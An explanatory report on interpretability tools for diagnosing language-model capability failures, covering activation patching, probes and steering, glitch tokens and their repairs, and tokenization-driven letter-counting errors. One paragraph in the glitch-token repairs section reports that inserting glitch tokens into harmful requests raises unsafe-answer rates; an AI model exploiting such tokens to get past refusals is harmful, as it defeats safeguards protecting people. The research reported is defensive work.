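# Using interpretability to find and fix capability failures in language models

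## How a failure is traced inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. To study one, researchers record the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, look for structure in them, and overwrite some of them to see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts this with behavioural testing, which compares only inputs and outputs. Concern for safety motivates many of the studies it surveys, but researchers can also use the same methods to debug models.

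A capability failure occurs when a model attempts a task and gets it wrong, such as by adding numbers incorrectly or miscounting the letters in a word. Refusals and deliberate deception are not capability failures. Behavioural tests can show that a model fails and how often, but they rarely identify the cause, which determines the right fix. For example, a model that answers a question about a building incorrectly may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it when the question uses a particular name for the building.

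### From prompt to prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". First, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are fixed chunks of text, often a word or part of one. "Colosseum" might be split into two or three tokens. The model receives only an identifying number for each token, which it uses to look up the token's embedding, a long vector of numbers learned during training.

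From here on every token position has a running vector of its own, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer reads the stream and adds to it. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one; as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, one pair of weight matrices in a head determines which positions it draws on and another pair determines what it carries over. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then processes each position by itself. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic of one layer is:

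stream after attention = stream before + outputs of all attention heads

stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP layer

At the last position, the stream starts as the embedding of "in", which contains no information about Italy. MLP layers at the position of "Colosseum" are usually thought to add facts about the landmark, and attention heads in later layers to copy the city to the last position. The unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, then gives each token a score, called a logit. A standard function turns these scores into probabilities, and if this process works, "Rome" gets the highest probability.

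The layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is a sum, and researchers can work out how much each component contributed to the score of "Rome". An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one position while it runs. All the tools below either read or change activations.

### Reading activations: the logit lens and the probe

The logit lens shows the layer at which an answer appears. Researchers take the activation at a middle layer, apply the unembedding to it as if the model ended there, and see which token scores highest. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction changes. When the model fails, the right answer may never appear, or it may score highest for several layers before a wrong one overtakes it, which points to a different fault. The method assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format that the last layer uses, which is often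 false. Barez and colleagues also stress that the lens is correlational, because it recovers tokens from an activation without testing whether later layers use them.

Researchers use a probe to test whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a given fact from the activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model flagged 65 of those, or 45%. Yet a probe on the model's 23rd layer had a 98.2% chance of rating a random hazardous case above a random benign one.

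The results support a weaker claim than Basu and colleagues' conclusion that the model has near-perfect knowledge and fails to act on it. The two percentages measure different things, and a better parser for the model's free-text answers raises the 45% to 73%. The source of the cases is also a confound. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that only told invented cases from real ones would score about 83%.

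An accurate probe does not establish that the model uses the information. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the fact in question. A sufficiently complex probe can also compute the fact from information that the model never combines. And the model may encode the fact only as a by-product. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that networks encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. One precaution is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy means little.

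Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels helps show whether its accuracy comes from information in the activations or from the probe's own capacity to learn the task. To test whether the model depends on that information, researchers have to change the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) subtracts the component of each activation that lies along the probe's direction, then measures the model's performance again. A drop in performance suggests that the information mattered, provided the subtraction did not also remove something else. The result is harder to interpret if performance stays the same, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

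### Testing causes: activation patching

Activation patching tests what an activation causes by replacing it with one from another run or from elsewhere in the same run. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but completes "The Flavian Amphitheatre is in", which names the same building, with "Paris". (This example is invented.) Following the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the working prompt and saves its activations, then runs the failing prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart and records how the output changes. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest.

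A convenient measure of the output is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". The share of it that a patch restores is:

share restored = (patched difference − failing difference) ÷ (working difference − failing difference)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it brought back the full margin of the working run.

| Run (invented numbers) | "Rome" | "Paris" | Difference | Share restored |
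|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working prompt | 15.0 | 11.0 | +4.0 | 1 |
| Failing prompt | 10.0 | 16.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| Failing, MLP output patched at layer 3, end of name | 10.2 | 16.0 | −5.8 | 0.02 |
| Failing, MLP output patched at layer 10, end of name | 14.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 | 0.70 |
| Failing, attention head patched at layer 20, last token | 14.5 | 12.5 | +2.0 | 0.80 |
| Failing, attention head patched at layer 22, last token | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 | 0.40 |

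The patch at layer 10 is the most informative. With the correct MLP output at that layer, the rest of the model scores "Rome" above "Paris", so the later layers work and the fault is at layer 10 or earlier. Patching the head at layer 20 restores more of the difference between the two scores but is less informative. In the working run, that head read activations that were already correct, so the patch also carries over the effects of earlier layers. The patch at layer 22 is misleading because it leaves the score of "Rome" unchanged and improves the difference only by lowering the score of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and advise checking the two scores separately.

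Researchers still prefer to measure a patch's effect by the difference in scores rather than the probability of the right answer. Components add to scores, and the same addition of 2 can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The choice of measure can change which parts of the model appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the last token of a sentence's subject appeared much more important under probability than under score differences. The formula for a patch's effect divides by the gap between the two runs, so it becomes erratic when that gap is small. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) excluded pairs of runs with a small gap and, as a control, repeated its patches with random vectors of matching size.

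Activations can also be patched from the failing run into the working one. This tests which components are necessary to keep the right answer, whereas patching from the working run into the failing one tests which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If two heads can each supply the city on their own, breaking one leaves the answer largely intact because the other takes over, so a researcher who only breaks components will underrate both. If two components are needed together, restoring either alone does nothing. These findings hold for the prompts tested, and a different pair of prompts may reveal different components.

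### Features and steering

A single activation mixes many pieces of information, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network used to separate this information. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the activation. Training penalises error in the rebuilt activation. It also penalises the total strength of the directions in use, so that only a few are active at a time. Many of these directions, called features, match a recognisable concept. Researchers name them by reading the texts that activate them most, so each name is a guess until an experiment supports it. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE hardly ever activate.

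Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The direction can be a feature, a probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, and a multiplier sets its strength. Steering can test a diagnosis and also serve as a repair.

These two tools make it possible to measure the difference between the information a probe can read from a model's activations and the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features, then ranked the features by how much a truthfulness probe relied on them and by how much they drove the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features common to both flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the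 probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

Basu and colleagues found the same gap when they tried to repair the missed hazards. They steered Qwen along the average difference between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed. At high strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and undid five correct detections, no better than a random direction. In a second model, Steerling-8B, suppressing concepts tied to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Intervening on SAE features changed no answers, but this is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Their SAE kept 1,455 features active per token, where 32 to 150 is common in SAEs that fix the number in advance, and it was trained on only 400 cases.

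This report describes two other tools alongside the cases that use them. Crosscoders learn one set of features for two models at once, and natural language autoencoders put activations into words.

### From symptom to engineering fix

Tracing a failure starts with a symptom, which needs checking before anyone examines the model's internals. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) investigated small models that are supposed to call software tools. The investigation began when the researchers found that their own benchmark had given a false positive for the larger of two models, which had never produced the structured output that a tool call requires. Basu and colleagues' answer parser had the opposite problem and made a model look worse than it was.

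The next step is to locate the failure, usually by patching. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the suspected component with random components of the same size and measuring the effect on unrelated behaviour. Researchers still need to find the cause after locating the failure. In the invented example, patching shows that the model has not retrieved the city by layer 10. The cause might be that the name "Flavian Amphitheatre" almost never appears near "Rome" in the training text. A researcher could test this by training the model on more text that contains both names close together and checking whether it then retrieves the city by that layer. A diagnosis is an account of which internal parts or training data produce a failure, supported by an experiment that changes them.

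A research repair is an intervention that corrects the failure in an experiment. It has to work on held-out inputs, which are examples that weren't used to find or tune it. It also has to leave other abilities intact. Steering hard towards "Rome" would correct the amphitheatre error, but it might also make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Italy. Finally, the repair should beat simpler methods that don't use the model's internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) makes prompting and ordinary fine-tuning the standard of comparison, and cites a benchmark on which both often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

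A repair can work even when the cause of the failure is still unknown. *EvalRx* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that diagnose and repair models, reports diagnosis and repair separately. On a set of audio questions, having the model verify an answer before committing to it raised held-out accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%, fixing 30 cases and breaking eight. None of the proposed mechanisms held up, so the result counts only as an "empirical repair". Similarly, in *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a probe could read geometric relations that the model's answers did not express, and light fine-tuning improved the answers substantially. The improvement does not show whether the fault was in the stored information or in the way the model used it, because fine-tuning can change both.

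An engineering fix is a change to the tokenizer, architecture, data, training or serving system that developers keep in a model people use. Establishing one takes a record that the change shipped, which no experiment can provide, and some reason to think that the diagnosis prompted it, because Orgad and colleagues count as actions only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. That second condition is hard to judge. In the tool-calling study, the targeted repair worked with roughly a thousandth of the training tokens used in an earlier, failed attempt, which suggests that the diagnosis helped, but a good engineer might have found the same recipe without it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly, as the proportion of errors that people fix with an explanation minus the proportion they fix without one. Such trials need human participants and are usually expensive.

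## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model never learned

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a language model behave erratically, usually because it appeared rarely or never in the training data. In early 2023, for example, when asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Glitch tokens arise mostly from how developers build vocabularies, and researchers can often detect them from the model's weights without running the model.

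### How the tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the tokens by accident while building a tool that searches for prompts leading to a chosen completion. The tool works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To explore this, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model of similar design, into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept appearing, though they had no obvious connection with the clusters.

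The researchers found that the embeddings of these strings lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the strings had the shortest embeddings. Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports that the odd tokens in GPT-2 XL instead tend to lie as far as possible from the average.

Rumbelow and Watkins next asked OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and it succeeded with the vast majority. They gave the few thousand remaining suspects to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to copy 374. They judged 241 of these "merely confused". Many were word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 drew evasions, unrelated words or insults.

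When the prompt contained three examples of correct copying, GPT-J repeated all 100 of a set of nonsense strings but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, so strange spelling does not explain the failures. A tokenizer splits nonsense strings into short, familiar pieces, which the model can copy one at a time. But " SolidGoldMagikarp" reaches the model as a single token, and the model can copy it only if it has already learned that token.

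### Why a vocabulary contains untrained tokens

Most developers build their tokenizer with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes and counts which neighbouring pairs occur most often in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and continues until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Any string that is common enough in the sample gets its own token. The developers then train the model, often on different and more carefully filtered text. If a string is missing from that text, its token stays in the vocabulary but the model learns nothing about it.

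Rumbelow and Watkins proposed this explanation because many of the strings looked like scraps of text from online shops, game logs and Reddit. The token " davidjl" may come from the name of a Reddit user. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) reports that this user had made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Even a single document can produce such tokens. The developers of StarCoder2, a coding model, published the text used to train its tokenizer, which allowed Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), to trace several of its long tokens to one file that repeats filler Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

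Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. BPE created " TheNitrome" as a step toward " TheNitromeFan", and once the longer token exists, the shorter one hardly ever appears on its own. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post based on a search of a recreation of GPT-2's training data, treats these fragments as a separate class.

Training affects the two vectors of a token missing from the training data differently. The embedding stays at its random starting value because the token never appears in the input, unless the developers use weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step. The unembedding vector changes at every step, because the model scores the whole vocabulary at each position and training lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. Since a missing token never comes next, training only lowers its score, and the unembedding vectors of all missing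 tokens end up pointing in a similar direction.

A request to repeat the token therefore fails because the input vector carries no useful information and the correct reply has a very low score. A comment on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, suggests another reason, that the parts of the model that copy earlier tokens have never had to copy this one.

### Finding the tokens from the weights

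Land and Bartolo, who worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, turned this account into a detection method.

One method for finding glitch tokens begins with the tokenizer alone. It converts each token to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result differs from the original token, the token is unreachable, meaning no input text can produce it. The usual cause is a configuration error. The method sets these tokens aside, along with tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind works in an automatically written test prompt.

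They then compute an indicator for every remaining token. Where a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the indicator is the length of the embedding:

length of token i = √(sum of the squares of the entries in its embedding)

A length near zero suggests that weight decay has shrunk the vector and that training has done nothing to counteract it. Other models use one matrix for both purposes, an arrangement called tied embeddings, so training moves every vector at every step. For these models Land and Bartolo take tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as bytes that never occur in valid text, and average their unembedding vectors into a reference vector u. They then measure how far the vector Eᵢ of each token points away from u:

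cosine distance of token i = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) ÷ (length of Eᵢ × length of u)

The distance is 0 for a vector that points along u and 1 for a vector perpendicular to it. Land and Bartolo also tried two more elaborate versions, which first remove what all the vectors have in common, and found no consistent improvement.

Finally, they test the model's behaviour on the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They put each token into three prompts so repetitive that the model would almost certainly repeat an ordinary token. If the token's probability stays below 1% in all three, they count it as a confirmed glitch token.

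Land and Bartolo were able to check the indicators against training data for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The indicators tracked how often a token had appeared in training across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were among the 993 ranked most suspicious by embedding length. Tokens in that group failed 18% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for the rest. Embedding length is therefore an effective filter, although most of the tokens it flags pass the test.

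They applied the method to 24 models. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, as in this selection:

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training text | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | Same as GPT-NeoX, with the same training text | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, with different training text | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
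| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from GPT-4's | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from GPT-4's | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

The first four rows are close to a controlled test of whether a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text causes glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX, Pythia and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, a large open collection of text. GPT-NeoX and Pythia also use a tokenizer built on the Pile, and they have 10 and 14 confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-J uses a tokenizer built on other text and has 200. OLMo uses a Pile tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has 178. The models differ in other ways too, but vocabulary size is nearly constant across the four, and Pythia and GPT-J are similar in size.

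The figure for Qwen is probably too low, since 83% of the tested tokens failed and many tokens just beyond the 2% cut-off would likely fail too.

### Searching by gradient

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, argue that fixed patterns in the embeddings will miss tokens in models with different architectures or training. Their program looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token t and computes the entropy of the prediction:

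H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v coming next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

To avoid computing this for every token, GlitchMiner starts from one token, called the pivot, and considers the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. It computes the gradient of the entropy at the pivot, which gives the rate at which entropy would change if the embedding moved in any direction. From this it estimates the entropy of each neighbour:

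estimated H(t) = H(pivot) + gradient · (embedding of t − embedding of pivot)

The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search stays among near neighbours. GlitchMiner tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it under all three prompts. Whichever of the eight tokens has the highest measured entropy becomes the next pivot.

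Across ten models, GlitchMiner's first 2,000 candidates contained an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 83 for GlitchHunter, a 2024 method that looks for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings. GlitchMiner's advantage over Land and Bartolo's method varies widely. On Llama 2 7B, it found 532 glitch tokens to their 186, but on Qwen2.5 7B it found slightly fewer than they did, 1,839 to 1,893.

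An average gain of 11% is modest, and the comparison may overstate GlitchMiner's advantage. Wu and colleagues describe Land and Bartolo's method as a search for short embeddings, but Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, such as Google's Gemma. GlitchMiner also began each search at the token with the shortest embedding, although random starting points worked about as well.

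### Glitch tokens in the models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models still have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of " Nameeee", which DeepSeek's models treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and the model responded with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

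The largest counts of glitch tokens come from tests that check more than repetition. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which asks a model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. The paper reports that GlitchQuiz detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods. For *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers ran GlitchQuiz on every vocabulary entry of ten open models. They report that an average of 14.9% of entries failed at least one task. The lowest rate was 11.9%, for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model.

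These rates are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's because they include spelling and counting errors. Models make those errors on ordinary words too, since they process text as tokens rather than letters. Counting only failures to repeat the token lowers the rates to between 7% and 10%, still far higher than Land and Bartolo's. Llama 3.1 8B has 11,733 such tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. GlitchQuiz counts any reply that is not an exact match, while Land and Bartolo require the token's probability to be below 1% on every prompt. Many of the extra tokens are probably fragments like "rastructure", the kind Rumbelow and Watkins called merely confused.

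The looser definition does capture a practical problem. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the failing tokens for each of five models and put them into questions, copying tasks and code. Tokenizing the same strings differently raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the original tokens caused a good part of the errors.

The evidence is weaker for the newest closed models. *GlitchPatch* lists Claude Opus 5 among the affected models, but the post it cites, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different behavior, in which a prompt made of ordinary words announces a text that never follows and Claude invents the missing text.

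### Repairs

Developers can prevent most glitch tokens by building the tokenizer on the model's own training text, as EleutherAI did for GPT-NeoX. Replacing the tokenizer after the model is trained takes more work, because the new vocabulary needs new embeddings and further training.

Removing glitch tokens from an existing tokenizer can cause more failures than it fixes. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce these tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. This fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose in both models. Normal tokens broke because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer assemble "Infrastructure" and splits it into three unfamiliar pieces.

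Other repairs leave the tokenizer unchanged. GlitchEdit, from the USENIX paper, replaces a glitch token's embedding with a mixture of that embedding and the embeddings of up to ten normal neighbours. *GlitchCleaner* (2026) adds small trainable branches to selected layers, increasing the model's size by less than 0.1%. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects activations in the middle of the model while it runs.

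GlitchPatch works on the input. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, tests the most promising candidates on the model, and stores the best one in a table. When the glitch token turns up in a prompt, the program substitutes the stored sequence. On ten models, the average results were:

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken |
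|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 0.024% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 0.012% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added weights in some layers | 70.7% | 0.046% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.1% | 0% |

GlitchPatch's inventors ran this comparison, though they also developed one of the methods it beats. The zero in the last row follows from the design, since the program never changes a normal token. The substitution table is specific to one version of one model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training. Building it took 22 minutes to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

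Glitch tokens can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the USENIX paper, Tang and colleagues report that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. The rate before repair appears to depend on the models and the method of attack. For *GlitchPatch*, the team inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them.

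### What developers changed

The clearest engineering fixes followed from Land and Bartolo's tokenizer check. They found that Gemma's tokenizer split special tokens for HTML tags before it could recognise them, and Google's Gemma team released a fix in response. They also traced several odd tokens in Cohere's models to an open-source Wikipedia parser, whose maintainers released the correction Land and Bartolo submitted. Both fixes have a documented link to the diagnosis, but they corrected faulty text processing, which didn't require looking inside a model.

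Fixes for under-trained tokens are less well documented. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that ChatGPT appeared from its behaviour to have been patched, but the same strings still produced strange output from other OpenAI models. New tokenizers later made the known strings harmless. Land and Bartolo found that tokens which broke Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, and that GPT-4o had a new and larger vocabulary. But there is no evidence that glitch tokens prompted these replacements, and developers have other reasons to replace a tokenizer, such as handling more languages with fewer tokens.

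GPT-4o's vocabulary introduced new glitch tokens, including phrases from Chinese lottery advertisements. OpenAI kept that vocabulary and extended it for *gpt-oss*, an open model released in 2025, according to its model card. Tang and colleagues have since disclosed their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives those companies a reason to act, but does not show that any of them has.

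### Vector lengths or mechanisms?

Land and Bartolo's method uses only a model's embedding and unembedding matrices, with no activation patching, features or account of what happens in the layers between. It does require an understanding of how training changes embeddings, because an embedding's length alone can mislead. An early version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused embeddings never shrank and Land and Bartolo had to rely on the unembedding matrix. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affected only the tokens present in each batch, and the unused embeddings stayed short but well above zero.

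Embedding length does not reliably identify glitch tokens in gpt-oss, and nobody has explained why. Finke found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, but nearly all were reserved placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text. The Chinese spam phrases had some of the longest embeddings in the vocabulary, yet when Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 of these phrases, the models failed to recognise many of them. If the phrases were absent from training, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings too. One commenter objected that several influences affect length, and that Finke assumed a form of weight decay that OpenAI may not have used.

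Methods that work on the model's deeper layers have not been better at repairing glitch tokens. Glitch tokens do produce unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers, which *GlitchProber* corrects, but this fixed the fewest tokens in the comparison above. By those layers, the model has already processed a meaningless vector. Substituting familiar tokens at the input avoids this, so the later layers need no correction.

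Developers can also detect glitch tokens without looking at a model's internals. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens on GPT-3 in 2023, and GlitchQuiz needs about 745,000 short prompts to cover the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, which a company that trains such models can afford. Checking the weights is cheaper and also works before a model can follow instructions. Land and Bartolo recommend doing this after small test runs, when developers can still change the tokenizer without retraining the full model.

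## Spelling, letter-counting and digit errors caused by tokenization

Tokenization also causes errors with ordinary, well-trained tokens, because a token's identifying number carries no information about the letters or digits inside it. In the best-known example, many chatbots in 2024 said that "r" occurs twice in "strawberry", when it occurs three times. According to The Argument, an online magazine, most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time.

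A model might receive the word "strawberry" as three numbers, which stand for the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. Tokens with similar spellings do not have similar numbers. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *StochasTok* that "book" is token 3092 in GPT-4o's vocabulary and "cook" is token 171691. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model must have learned from other text that "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and it must then add them.

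### How a model learns to spell

Embeddings contain some spelling information. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) trained a small network to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone, and *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) used probes to test whether a token contains a given letter. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) repeated the second test with tokens matched for length, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter and a probe can score well just by detecting length. Matching lowered accuracy on GPT-J from 88.0% to 84.0%; guessing would score 50%.

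To find out where this knowledge comes from, they trained small models on normal and altered text. The model trained on normal text reached 66.7%. This fell to 53.8% when they replaced every token with a fixed random string, which keeps the grammar but breaks links between spelling and meaning, such as the one between "dreams" and "dreaming".

In another version, they replaced each letter with a new random one every time it appeared, which removed all spelling patterns from the text. The probe still reached 58.2% with a BPE tokenizer, but only 50.0% when each whole word was a token. The remaining information must come from the tokenizer. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, and that order affects which tokens can follow each other. This gives the model indirect evidence about the letters at the tokens' edges.

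Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied how models use their knowledge of a token's letters to spell it. Given three examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of single tokens correctly, while Amber 6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86%. In three of the four models tested, a probe could identify a token's first letter from its embedding over 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. Probes on higher layers did better. Their accuracy typically dipped in the middle of the model and then rose sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call a "breakthrough" layer, which in Llama is a little before the halfway point.

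They conclude that models assemble most of a token's spelling in the middle and upper layers. But the comparison is somewhat biased against the embedding. By the time the model writes the sixth letter of "libert", it has already written "l i b e r", so "t" is easy to guess. Only the probes on the layers can use those earlier letters. Near the last layer, a probe also mostly reads the letter the model is about to write.

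### Why counting fails when the letters are readable

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the next token as the answer, so the models could not write out any steps first. The correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while the base versions of Llama gave each answer about equally often.

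A linear probe on the word's last token recovered the correct letter count over 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model answered incorrectly. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Much of the information therefore reaches that token, but some is lost.

The 80% figure probably overstates what the models encode. Datta and colleagues sampled words by count alone, and words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one. The probe could therefore use word length to predict the count, as Sato and Sasano describe. Rare letters also make the task easier. Few words contain "q" twice, so a probe for "q" has fewer counts to choose from.

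Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one. The gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap and its MLP added another 8. The researchers call these components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct count.

The evidence for suppression is weak. Datta and colleagues measured the gap on prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive by the end. It would also widen late if the last layers were only converging on a guess. Activation patching gives some support, since one attention head in Qwen's final layer made the answer worse when it received activations from a prompt with the right count. But patching found no head that specialises in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. A more direct test would be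 to switch off the suspected components and see whether the correct count appears. Datta and colleagues did not attempt a repair.

Tokenization hides letters from models, but counting can also fail for other reasons. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied counting repeated tokens, which requires no knowledge of spelling, and traced the errors to a failure to route information to the output. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested a theory that the size of a model's embeddings limits how many different letters it can count, and found no clear link between accuracy and the number of different letters in a word.

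Models can learn to count characters inside tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks the length of a line of text. Attention heads in its first layer multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for the actual token lengths, which the embeddings contain. Training may explain why models can track line length but struggle to count letters. Tracking length helps a model predict text with lines of a fixed width, whereas *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) notes that models see little data about individual letters.

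### Writing the letters out

In a chain of thought, a model can spell out a word as "s t r a w b e r r y", which makes each letter a separate token that attention heads can find. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right answer when the user first asked for a list of the letters. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, answered correctly without this extra request but took about 22 seconds. Anthropic once instructed Claude in its published system prompts to number the letters one by one before answering, but the prompts for Claude 4 and later models omit this instruction. Models can also write code to count the letters, and *LLM The Genius Paradox* found that Python programs written by models counted perfectly.

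The "strawberry" question is no longer a good test, because models can give the well-known answer of three without counting. In a forum post titled *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 models also answered three for this misspelling, which has four rs. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that ChatGPT could now pass the test. TechRadar (2026) reports that users soon found it failed on "cranberry".

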